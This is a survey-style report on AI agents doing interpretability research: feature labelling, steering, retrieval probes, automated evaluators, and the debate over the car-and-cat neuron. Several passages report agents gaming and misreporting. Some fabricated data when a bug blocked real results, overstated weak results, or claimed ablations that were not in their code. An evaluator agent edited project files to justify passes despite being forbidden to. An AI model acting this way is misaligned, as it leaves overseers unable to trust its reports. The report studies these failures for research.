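A more important reason for the gap is probably that the agents couldn't steer Gemma. Their interface returned only activations and positions, so they had to guess from these how a feature would change Gemma's replies. They had no way to test their guesses, though Tan and colleagues conclude that they "lag in causal validation". The benchmark therefore measures how well features chosen by their activations steer Gemma.

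Arad and colleagues had already criticised choosing features by their activations, and later studies support them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested methods that pick the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, and found that the top-scoring features alone weren't the best choice for steering. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 features in Gemma-2-2B with reliable descriptions of both input and output. The two descriptions didn't match for 70.7% of the features. One feature, for example, fires on the word "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst".

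Liu and colleagues built an agent that can change a feature and see which words become more likely. They used its findings to decide which of 500 AxBench features were worth steering with, and plotted the average steering score against the share of features kept. The area under this curve was 23% larger than with no selection and 31% larger than with Arad and colleagues' output score, so the output score did slightly worse here than no selection. The agent's results suggest that interventions help an agent choose features, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the same agent without them.

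The expert features cast some doubt on this explanation because they steer much better, even though all but the cat feature were apparently also chosen by their activations. However, someone must have steered with them to set their strengths, and *SAEScientist-Bench* doesn't report whether those results influenced which features were chosen.

The repeated runs give a rough estimate of how much a steering test could help. If each agent had steered with the features from its three runs and kept the best one for each task, Grok 4.6's steering score would have risen from 31.5 to 46.0, closing 55% of its gap with the expert features. The average score over all ten agents would have risen from 26.8 to 36.7, closing about a third of the gap. Part of this gain is selection noise, but the estimate also leaves out candidates that the agents measured and never submitted. In 27 of the 35 searches where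 Opus 5 passed over the expert feature, it had already tested that feature's activations, so one steering comparison could have shown it which feature had more effect on Gemma's replies.

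## Agents that revise explanations and agents that check research

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench start with a concept and look for its feature, while other agents start with a feature and work out what it means. A language model that labels a feature from its top-activating texts usually gets one attempt and can't test its label. Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) suspected in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* that this is why some features seem impossible to interpret.

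### Testing and revising a description

Some agents propose a description of a feature, test it on new texts, and revise it after seeing how the feature responds. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent of this kind in the research programme SPAR in late 2025. To find out whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature, their agent wrote sentences about music videos. The results showed that the feature responds to recorded evidence and not to videos in general. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that tests several explanations of the same feature, because one feature can respond to more than one pattern.

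In detection scoring, which Wang and colleagues used in their study of 90 SAEs, a judge model uses a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with highlighted tokens and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Neither score depends on how the feature affects the output of the model being studied.

Maher and colleagues report that their agents achieve 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than existing automated methods on features that are hard to interpret. The agents also found that a feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers fires on tokens representing conceptual parallelism. The researchers conclude that people may be able to understand more features than earlier studies suggested.

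Comparisons on hard features can overstate the benefit of revising an explanation. If researchers call a feature hard because its first description scored badly, some of those scores will be low by chance, and another one-shot description would also tend to score higher. Rerunning the one-shot method on the same features would show how much of the gain comes from revision.

### Four revisions against one original

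In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) compared original and revised descriptions of features in Gemma 2 models. Their agent revised each description up to four times and ranked all the versions by seven measures, including forms of detection and fuzzing. The original description of one feature mentioned knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised versions added that the text is informal French.

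Each feature had one original explanation and four revisions, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call this a consistent improvement, but only the Claude 4 Sonnet result is above 80%. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first more often than any single revision.

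The 80% figure assumes that the five scores vary independently. If the revisions are nearly identical, as they were for the French feature, the figure could be as low as 50%, and the Gemini and Claude results would suggest a real gain. A clearer test would compare the original with only the last revision, on new texts.

Liu and colleagues scored their agent's descriptions of 100 features before and after revision. The score for describing what activates a feature combines how often the feature fires on texts that fit the description with how often it does not fire on similar texts that don't fit. This score rose from 82.1% to 91.4%. Some of the gain may be selection noise, because the agent received its scores after each round and kept its best attempt.

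A second score measures how well a description covers the tokens that the feature promotes. Suppose amplifying a feature raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "the" by 1, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. A broader description that also covers "fierce" loses 1 point for that decrease and scores 0.67.

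On this measure, Liu and colleagues' agent scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that describes the changes in one attempt. Some of the difference is probably because only the agent could revise its answer to improve this score. The choice of judge model probably doesn't explain much of the difference, since a second judge model gave the same pass-or-fail decision in 87.1% of cases.

### When the score ignores steering

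Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could steer the model too. They added steering to help the agent recognise output features, the kind that Arad and colleagues recommend for steering. They had examined 50 one-shot descriptions from Delphi, a widely used library for explaining features, and found fault with 19. Seven of those 19 described the inputs of what seemed to be output features.

Steering brought no measurable gain. On 27 features, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% and Delphi's averaged 83.8%. The agent rarely used the steering tool, because what it learned from steering didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it tried 45 rewordings in a row to gain about 2% instead of investigating further. Liu and colleagues gave their agent more reason to intervene by also scoring its descriptions of the output.

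Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked interpretability researchers to describe the same features, using their own test prompts and steering. The researchers' descriptions averaged only 67.6%. One researcher wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This description scored 55% for detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low human scores as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how well any description can score. A simpler explanation is that the scoring method penalises good descriptions. Knowing what a feature does to the output doesn't help the judge predict which texts activate it, and careful qualifications can confuse the judge. The judge was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of detailed descriptions.

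### Looking up similar activations

Another agent, HARP, works without an SAE. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built it to explain a single activation by finding similar ones. They ran about 3,900 documents through Gemma 2 9B and stored 26 million activations, each with the text around its token. The agent runs on GPT-4o mini and isn't given the text that produced the activation it has to explain.

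The agent first retrieves the texts whose activations are most similar to the target and looks for a common theme, such as music. It then builds a linear probe for the theme by averaging the activations of texts that fit and, if useful, subtracting the average of texts that don't. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the target activation, the agent removes the theme with

a′ = a − (a·u) u

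It then searches again with a′. Suppose the music direction is (1, 0), the law direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation contains 3 units of music and 1 of law. Its value is (3.6, 0.8), which is much closer to music than to law. Removing the music direction leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to music and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with law, so the next search should find legal texts.

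The agent is instructed to accept a theme only if it disappears from the next set of results. This checks the theme against other activations, but not against the model's behaviour.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with two trained tools: a set of Gemma Scope SAEs and an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that researchers insert into it.

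In the first test, each tool named five main concepts in the average activation of a passage, which was either a summary of a US bill or a paragraph from Wikipedia. A judge model rated how much of each passage's content the five concepts covered, and HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high as the other tools'. HARP's database originally contained too few legal texts to describe the bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some that weren't in the test. Being able to add texts without retraining is an advantage of HARP, but they adjusted only HARP, and did so after seeing it perform poorly.

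These are the results of the other tests:

| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ten AxBench concepts (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUROC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Steering towards those concepts (score from 0 to 2) | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.02 |
| Guessing a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Guessing the gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

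The detection test had only two to eight closely related texts per concept, so the second row is less certain than the first. For steering, HARP scored ten times as high as the SAE but still did badly. The SAE features scored above zero for only one of the ten concepts.

The last two tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. Twenty of these models give hints about a secret word without saying it. The tools were given activations from a prompt such as "Hint me", and a related guess, such as "music" for "song", also counted as correct. HARP outperformed both other tools only on gender, and the oracle was better at guessing the words, although Balasubramanian and Feizi claim in their abstract that HARP outperforms both at eliciting secrets.

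### Do trained tools add anything?

Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained tools don't provide insights beyond what is in their training data. They compare an SAE or an oracle to a lossy database, which compresses many activations and loses some information. If searching the original activations works just as well, training has added little.

Most of the tests don't support this conclusion directly, because HARP didn't use its database in them. In the detection, steering and gender tests, the agent wrote pairs of sentences, one with the concept and one without, and made an ordinary steering vector from them. Such vectors had already beaten SAEs in AxBench. For the secret words, the agent searched the database once and guessed from the results, with no revision. Only the first test used the full cycle of searching, building a probe, removing a theme and searching again.

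HARP also didn't search the data used to train the tools it was compared with. Balasubramanian and Feizi say that Gemma Scope's SAEs learned from about a billion activations, while HARP's database has 26 million from other documents. HARP's success with less data is impressive, but it doesn't show that everything the trained tools found was already in their data. The oracle's lead on secret words suggests that training can add something, though Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute most of the oracle's success there to retrieval.

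All the tests ask about topics or simple attributes, which similar texts are likely to reveal. HARP's tools can't express a concept that the model computes over several layers or represents nonlinearly. In their discussion, Balasubramanian and Feizi claim more modestly that the results are a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not an upper bound on what trained methods can do. They call for benchmarks that retrieval alone can't solve.

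### Errors in agents' experiments

Agents can also run whole experiments, from a plan to code and a written report. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of such work with an agent called Scribe. It gives no figures for time saved or error rates, and Goodfire has an interest in showing that agents are useful because it sells interpretability tools.

Goodfire found Scribe useful for testing ideas quickly, such as steering an image generator with the difference between activations for smiling and frowning faces. Scribe works in a notebook that keeps a large model loaded, so it can fix a small error without rerunning the whole program. Several agents can work on the same question at once, or follow up a successful experiment in different directions.

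In one trial, Scribe received the DNA model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, with instructions to find interesting features. It found a feature for ribosomal RNA that researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported. Goodfire also values agents' wide knowledge. A machine-learning specialist might not recognise TAA, TAG and TGA as the sequences that end a gene's protein-coding region, but an agent recognises them immediately.

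Most of the errors that Goodfire's researchers noticed made results look better than they were. Agents sometimes generated artificial data when a bug kept them from getting real results. They described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" and emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. They also accepted an accuracy of 100% that came from a bug.

Goodfire says human review is now the main bottleneck. It uses other models as critics to reduce this work, either during an experiment or afterwards. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

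### Running the code behind the report

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, turned this kind of criticism into a fixed procedure. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code and uses Scribe to execute experiments. It goes through a checklist with three parts:

- Coherence covers whether the code follows the plan, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the report justifies its choices and gives margins of error.
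- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs correctly. A new session also repeats the experiment from the plan and code, without seeing the report, and its results have to come within 5% of the originals.
- Generalisability covers whether the finding holds for another model and new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. One successful example is enough to pass each check.

The coherence checks are meant to catch errors such as GLM-5.2's misreading of its own measurement in SAEScientist-Bench or the bug Claude missed in Chanin's project.

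Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were published human research projects. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Some of these failures were minor, such as repeated code, but others undermined the conclusions.

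One agent looked for the circuit, or set of components, that GPT-2 uses to work out which person a sentence refers to. It reported that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis. But the circuit on its own gave −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, so it slightly preferred the wrong one.

Another agent claimed to have found the components that handle unanswerable questions. Ablating them had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human reviewer noted only that the justification was insufficient, while MechEvalAgent pointed to the failed control.

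A third agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 using only the first 20 examples, and didn't disclose this. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so using fewer examples hadn't made the result look better. The human reviewer found no problem there.

The published projects had problems too. One paper reported results from probes and from attacks on its method, but the code for both was missing.

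Chenhao Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's developers, described other failures in a talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Some agents reported running ablations that didn't appear in their code. Another agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had received.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the checks. Most checks pass, so even a careless evaluator could agree with the reviewers fairly often, and the failures are more informative. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the reviewers found. In one that it missed, an agent had presented a result from a single translation task as an average over all tasks.

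MechEvalAgent also reported 51 failures that the reviewers hadn't. Bai and colleagues count these as problems that people overlooked, and the reviewers gave its assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5. But the reviewers were rating their own system, and some of the 51 may be false alarms. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run, which catches more problems but adds false alarms. When they required at least two failures, agreement with the reviewers rose to 89.4%. MechEvalAgent's judgments about whether code was redundant also differed from the reviewers' most of the time, but this matters little for the conclusions.

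When MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. These restricted versions marked far too many checks as failed. Part of the drop follows from the checklist, since an evaluator can't confirm that code runs without running it.

The full version tended to be too lenient in unclear cases. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and monitored changes.

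### Who evaluates the evaluator?

Tan argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers also automate part of the evaluation. Agents can already run more experiments than people can check. The reviewers in Bai and colleagues' study averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a published one.

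But someone then has to check the evaluator, and Tan says researchers don't yet know how to do this. If another agent does it, that agent needs checking too. People can examine only a sample, and the comparison above shows that they also miss errors. If the same model does the research and evaluates it, it may make the same mistake twice. Using a critic model from another company, such as GPT-5 in Goodfire's example, may reduce this risk.

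The problem is less serious for questions that a computer can settle, such as whether a file works or a correlation comes out at 0.66, because anyone can rerun the file. It is harder to judge whether a conclusion is justified or a finding generalises, and Tan notes that human reviewers often disagree about what it means for a study to generalise.

Researchers could also test an evaluator on errors they plant. They could take a sound project, delete an ablation from the code or limit a calculation to 20 examples, and leave the report unchanged. They could then measure what share of the planted errors the evaluator misses. The errors it reports in untouched projects that experts had already checked carefully would help to measure its false alarms.

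## The car-and-cat neuron and the choice of what to explain

The agents in the last few sections worked towards a score or through a checklist, and neither gives anyone a reason to re-examine a description that the whole field already accepts. One such description concerned a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. (A neuron is one unit in a layer that computes a single number and passes it on.) This neuron responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that mixes unrelated concepts.

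In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misinterpreted the car-and-cat neuron. According to the paper, the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata had helped establish the earlier interpretation as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020), the paper that made the neuron famous.

### What the old reading supported

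The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network that has more concepts than neurons puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. If that is why the neuron responds to cats and cars, the pairing is arbitrary. Studying the neuron would then tell us little, and researchers would first have to separate the concepts, which is what SAEs are for.

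*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concludes that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

### Foxes, flames and fireboats

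Early work on InceptionV1 relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an artificial image until a neuron fires as strongly as possible. Gao (高, 2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that this can mislead, because the training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the artificial images whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team therefore tuned the program so that its images activate the network as real photographs do. The team also looked at what inhibits the neuron. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped water jets of a fireboat excite it, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), Cammarata also examined the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons.

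The flames and water jets are the best evidence, because a mixture of "cat" and "car" would not be expected to fire on them. A fox's face looks too much like a cat's to help. The round shapes are weaker evidence than they seem, because InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero, so the neuron sends later layers the same output for a ball as for anything else that leaves it inactive. All of these are also chosen examples, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature was.

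Cammarata withdraws a second classic case. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". Agents retested the circuit by tracing gradients and ablating connections, and Gao reports that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

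### Growing by small steps

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch to see what a network does when it has too few neurons. Each of the ten neurons took on a broader but still recognisable job, rather than the jumble that superposition might lead us to expect. One neuron covered curves and rings, whereas the original model had used ten neurons for curves at different angles.

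This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. Superposition works best for concepts that rarely appear together, and curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory doesn't clearly predict neurons that respond to unrelated concepts in this layer. Recursive generalization also risks explaining too much, because enough steps can connect almost any two concepts. Gao illustrates it with a neuron for rapeseed flowers that extends to yellow things, then round things, then dogs in fields of flowers, and finally broccoli. One could test the idea by following a neuron during training and checking whether it came to respond to the intermediate concepts first.

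### What 90% counts

In language models like Qwen3-32B, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. Cammarata calls the two sides poles and estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of poles in that model have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the estimate depends on what counts as one thing and on how far one looks into weak activations, and included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

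Counting poles separately also makes the figure higher than it would be for whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Even these neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one at each pole. DeepTech深科技 points out that the 90% also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and criteria all differ.

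A blind test gives firmer evidence. One agent described a neuron, and another agent, which saw only the description, wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. The test used a random sample of 200 neurons. Where the description could be assessed, the neuron fired strongly on 76% of the texts meant to activate it and 11% of the similar texts.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a more careful claim. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and grouped each neuron's strong activations by their role in the model's computation. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But they also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on where one sets the boundaries of a concept.

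### Potts, Hilton and Nanda

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three researchers' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

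Potts spoke before the companion paper came out, and that paper's experiments answer part of the charge that the idea is a hunch. They don't answer Hilton, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still understand almost nothing about how millions of them produce an answer together, although it is unclear how anyone would measure 0.01%. Nanda's view fits the direction of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had turned in 2025 from reverse-engineering whole networks to practical problems. For such problems, it matters less whether neurons have neat descriptions.

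Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

### What a neuron adds

A month after the essay, two researchers at Anthropic approached the question from the output side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from the fact that a language model's neuron always writes along the same vector w. If its activation is a, it changes the token's list of numbers by

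h ← h + a w

Shone and Dunlap interpreted what neurons add in this way, then tested their interpretations by ablating neurons or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron has the same effect in both cases, which is to add "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

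The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things, in different models. A neuron could fire on many unrelated texts and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test, as the "John" neuron does. Their result weakens the old objection to neurons but doesn't show that every neuron detects a single concept.

### Images on which the two readings disagree

Ordinary photographs can't distinguish between the two readings of the car-and-cat neuron. If an agent had tested the description "cat faces or car fronts" with the blind procedure above, it would have produced pictures of cat faces and car fronts, which activate the neuron, and near-misses such as round-faced dogs, which don't. The old description could easily have passed. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives, since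 the usual methods can find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

A better test would separate the shape from the objects:

| Images | If the neuron mixes "cat" and "car" | If it detects a V |
|---|---|---|
| V shape without a cat or car, such as a folded napkin or a water jet | Silent | Fires |
| Cat or car without a V, such as a cat from behind or a car with a rounded front | Fires | Silent |
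| Cat face or car front with a V | Fires | Fires |
| Neither | Silent | Silent |

Only the first two rows can decide the question. People who don't know the neuron's activations should sort the images, because someone hoping to find a V can see one in many pictures. The experimenter could also narrow or widen the V in small steps. If the neuron detects the shape, its activation should change similarly whether the V belongs to a cat, a car or a napkin.

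If the neuron does not fire in the second row, the old description could still be right, because a cat seen from behind lacks a face as well as a V. To tell the two readings apart, the experimenter would need cat faces with the pointed outline edited out and everything else left unchanged.

The next step is to ablate the neuron on each image and record which class scores change. If later layers use it as a general signal for V shapes, ablation should lower the "fireboat" score on pictures of fireboats as well as the cat and car scores. If only the cat and car scores fall, the neuron detects one shape that the network uses for two purposes. Both sides would then be partly right, because what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, a distinction Arad and colleagues make. Ablating other neurons that fire about as strongly on the same images would provide a baseline for judging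 these changes.

Ablating the neuron may also change nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If InceptionV1 has several neurons for similar shapes, the others could make up for the missing one, and the experimenter would have to ablate them together.

As a further control against finding patterns by chance, the experimenter could pick random pairs of image classes, such as violins and sheep, and ask people or agents to find a shape common to both. If they usually succeed, the shape Cammarata found for cats and cars is weak evidence, and the case for the V depends on the new images.

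Even if the V explanation clearly proved better, that would settle the meaning of only one neuron in one old image model. It wouldn't show how common real mixtures are, and DeepTech深科技 notes that superposition has other theoretical and experimental support.

### Neurons or SAE features?

The test would also not settle which unit researchers should explain. Neurons are already part of the model, and their contributions add up exactly to what their part of the layer produces, so they avoid the reconstruction error that complicates experiments with SAEs. Gao also reports that the SAE features Cammarata examined responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, though a broad feature may stand for a general concept.

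In some comparisons, neurons perform about as well as trained tools. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control behaviour on one task. In the safety tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

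Neurons may become less convenient units of explanation as models grow. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a full explanation of one prediction might keep getting longer as models grow.

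The answer may also depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons that read from and write to it. Compression is much more necessary in the list than in the neurons. In Llama 2 7B, for example, about 350,000 neurons write to only 4,096 numbers. Most of the SAEs in this report work on that list, so they could be useful there even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

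A fair comparison would use the same number of neurons and SAE features. Agents could describe 100 of each and predict how ablating them will change the model's answers to new prompts. The choice of prompts would matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, and ordinary text contains few of those.

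### Who would have doubted it?

This case may have needed a person to question the description, because no score was low and "cat faces and car fronts" predicted the neuron's strongest images well. An agent rewarded for accurate descriptions would have had little to gain from replacing that description, much as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent preferred rewording to steering. When Claude adapted a 2010 algorithm for Chanin's SAE, it was improving an existing metric. According to Gao, Cammarata had noticed over the years that neurons looked clearer each time the tools improved, and this experience led Cammarata to suspect the tools.

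But people also kept the old reading for years, including the person who finally rejected it. Cammarata thinks automated research can take this work much further. If neurons are readable as they are, interpretability becomes a very large number of small questions. For each one, agents can propose an answer, trace the neuron's connections and look for counterexamples. Goodfire's agents have already examined up to 100,000 graphs of how neurons influence one another. DeepTech深科技 reports that Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each explained neuron helps to explain its neighbours.

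This argument depends on the claim in dispute. If much of a model's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, a complete list of descriptions of individual neurons could still leave that behaviour unexplained. Errors could also spread, since an agent that trusts a wrong description of one neuron may use it to explain the next.

The only evidence so far on who can doubt a settled description is one case in which nobody had asked an agent to try. Researchers could give a model trained before October 2026 the car-and-cat neuron among several dozen others with long-accepted descriptions, and tell it only to report which descriptions it would reject and why. Including descriptions that have already survived careful tests would show whether the agent can tell a mistaken description from a sound one or just objects to everything.

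## How researchers propose to divide the work with AI

Cammarata's plan to have agents explain neurons one at a time is one of several proposals for dividing interpretability work between people and AI. Most of the others date from 2025, so we can now compare them with what agents did in 2026. Their proponents broadly agree that agents should start with work whose results are easy to check. They disagree about how much interpretability work is easy to check, and whether a well-designed score could make the invention of new kinds of method easy to check too.

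### Automating a procedure and automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes pipeline automation, in which an AI follows a procedure designed by people, from research automation, in which the AI also supplies ideas. In interpretability, pipeline automation includes labelling features, combining features into circuits by a fixed procedure, and measuring each label's false positive and false negative rates. Hobbhahn thought in April 2025 that AI could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about research automation.

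Hobbhahn expects some interpretability research to be much easier to automate than the rest. The easiest projects make small changes within a method, such as trying several activation functions in an SAE, and mostly just take time to run. It is harder to improve part of a method, such as the labelling of SAE features, and compare the new version rigorously with the old one. Hobbhahn expects new paradigms to be the hardest to automate. One example is APD, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. This work needs theoretical insight as well as competent experiments, and researchers have struggled for about five years to settle how to evaluate a new approach.

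Hobbhahn's distinctions also apply to probes and steering vectors, though Hobbhahn doesn't mention them. AlphaEvolve's search for probe designs and Chanin's work with Claude show that agents can now do both of the easier kinds of project. The rigorous comparison was the weaker part of Chanin's project, since a bug in Claude's own code led it to reject one idea.

To prepare for more capable agents, Hobbhahn recommends writing up well-defined projects, building metrics that are hard to game, and looking for safety methods that reliably improve with more computing power. Goodfire expects interpretability to improve this way soon, so that researchers can predict how much more interpretable a model will become for a given amount of computing. However, more effort doesn't automatically help, since the agents in SAEScientist-Bench that made more requests didn't tend to find better features.

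### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a metric. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments can show that an idea is wrong. In conceptual research, people mostly have to judge whether an argument is right, which is a much weaker check. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that experiments or formal proofs can check. AI agents could then do a great deal of work on better ways to evaluate research, which would help people automate conceptual research.

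A single interpretability project can involve all of these. Researchers can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and test whether ablating a feature changes an answer. But whether a neuron that fires on a V shape in cats, cars and flames has one function or several depends partly on an argument about what counts as one function.

Carlsmith also distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. We usually have some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. Similar evidence about an AI may be harder to get, so reviewers have to rely more on checking the research itself. That check isn't fully reliable, because human experts often disagree about which alignment research is good.

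### Rewarding a method for helping another agent

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes turning the search for new interpretability methods into optimising a measurable score. One agent would develop a method, and a second agent would use it to answer questions about a model's behaviour. The reward would depend on whether the method made the second agent faster or more accurate.

The method first analyses the model's weights and activations without knowing which questions will follow, much as a researcher trains an SAE before choosing a concept to study. The second agent then attempts each task twice, once with the method and its analysis and once without them. A simple version of the reward for one task is

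R = (p₁ − p₀) + c(F₀ − F₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the second agent's accuracy with and without the method, F₁ and F₀ are the computing it uses, and c sets how much a saving in computing is worth. If the method raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 and cuts computing from 10 units to 4, then with c at 0.02 the reward is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. The total reward is the average over all tasks. The initial analysis doesn't count towards the computing, because its results can serve any number of tasks.

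Possible tasks include predicting which of several training examples would improve a model most and estimating how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt. An agent could answer both by brute force, so a right answer wouldn't show that an interpretability method had helped. The reward therefore includes how much the agent reduces the computation needed. Using unseen tasks prevents the first agent from training a separate probe for each one.

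The scheme doesn't let judge models set the reward, because the first agent might learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This excludes some of the questions that matter most for safety, such as in which situations a model behaves badly, if only a judge model can recognise the bad behaviour.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* forecasts, with 66% confidence, that AI will be able to automate open-ended interpretability research between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this research requires AI that can complete tasks taking a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days. The doubling times draw on work by the evaluation group METR.

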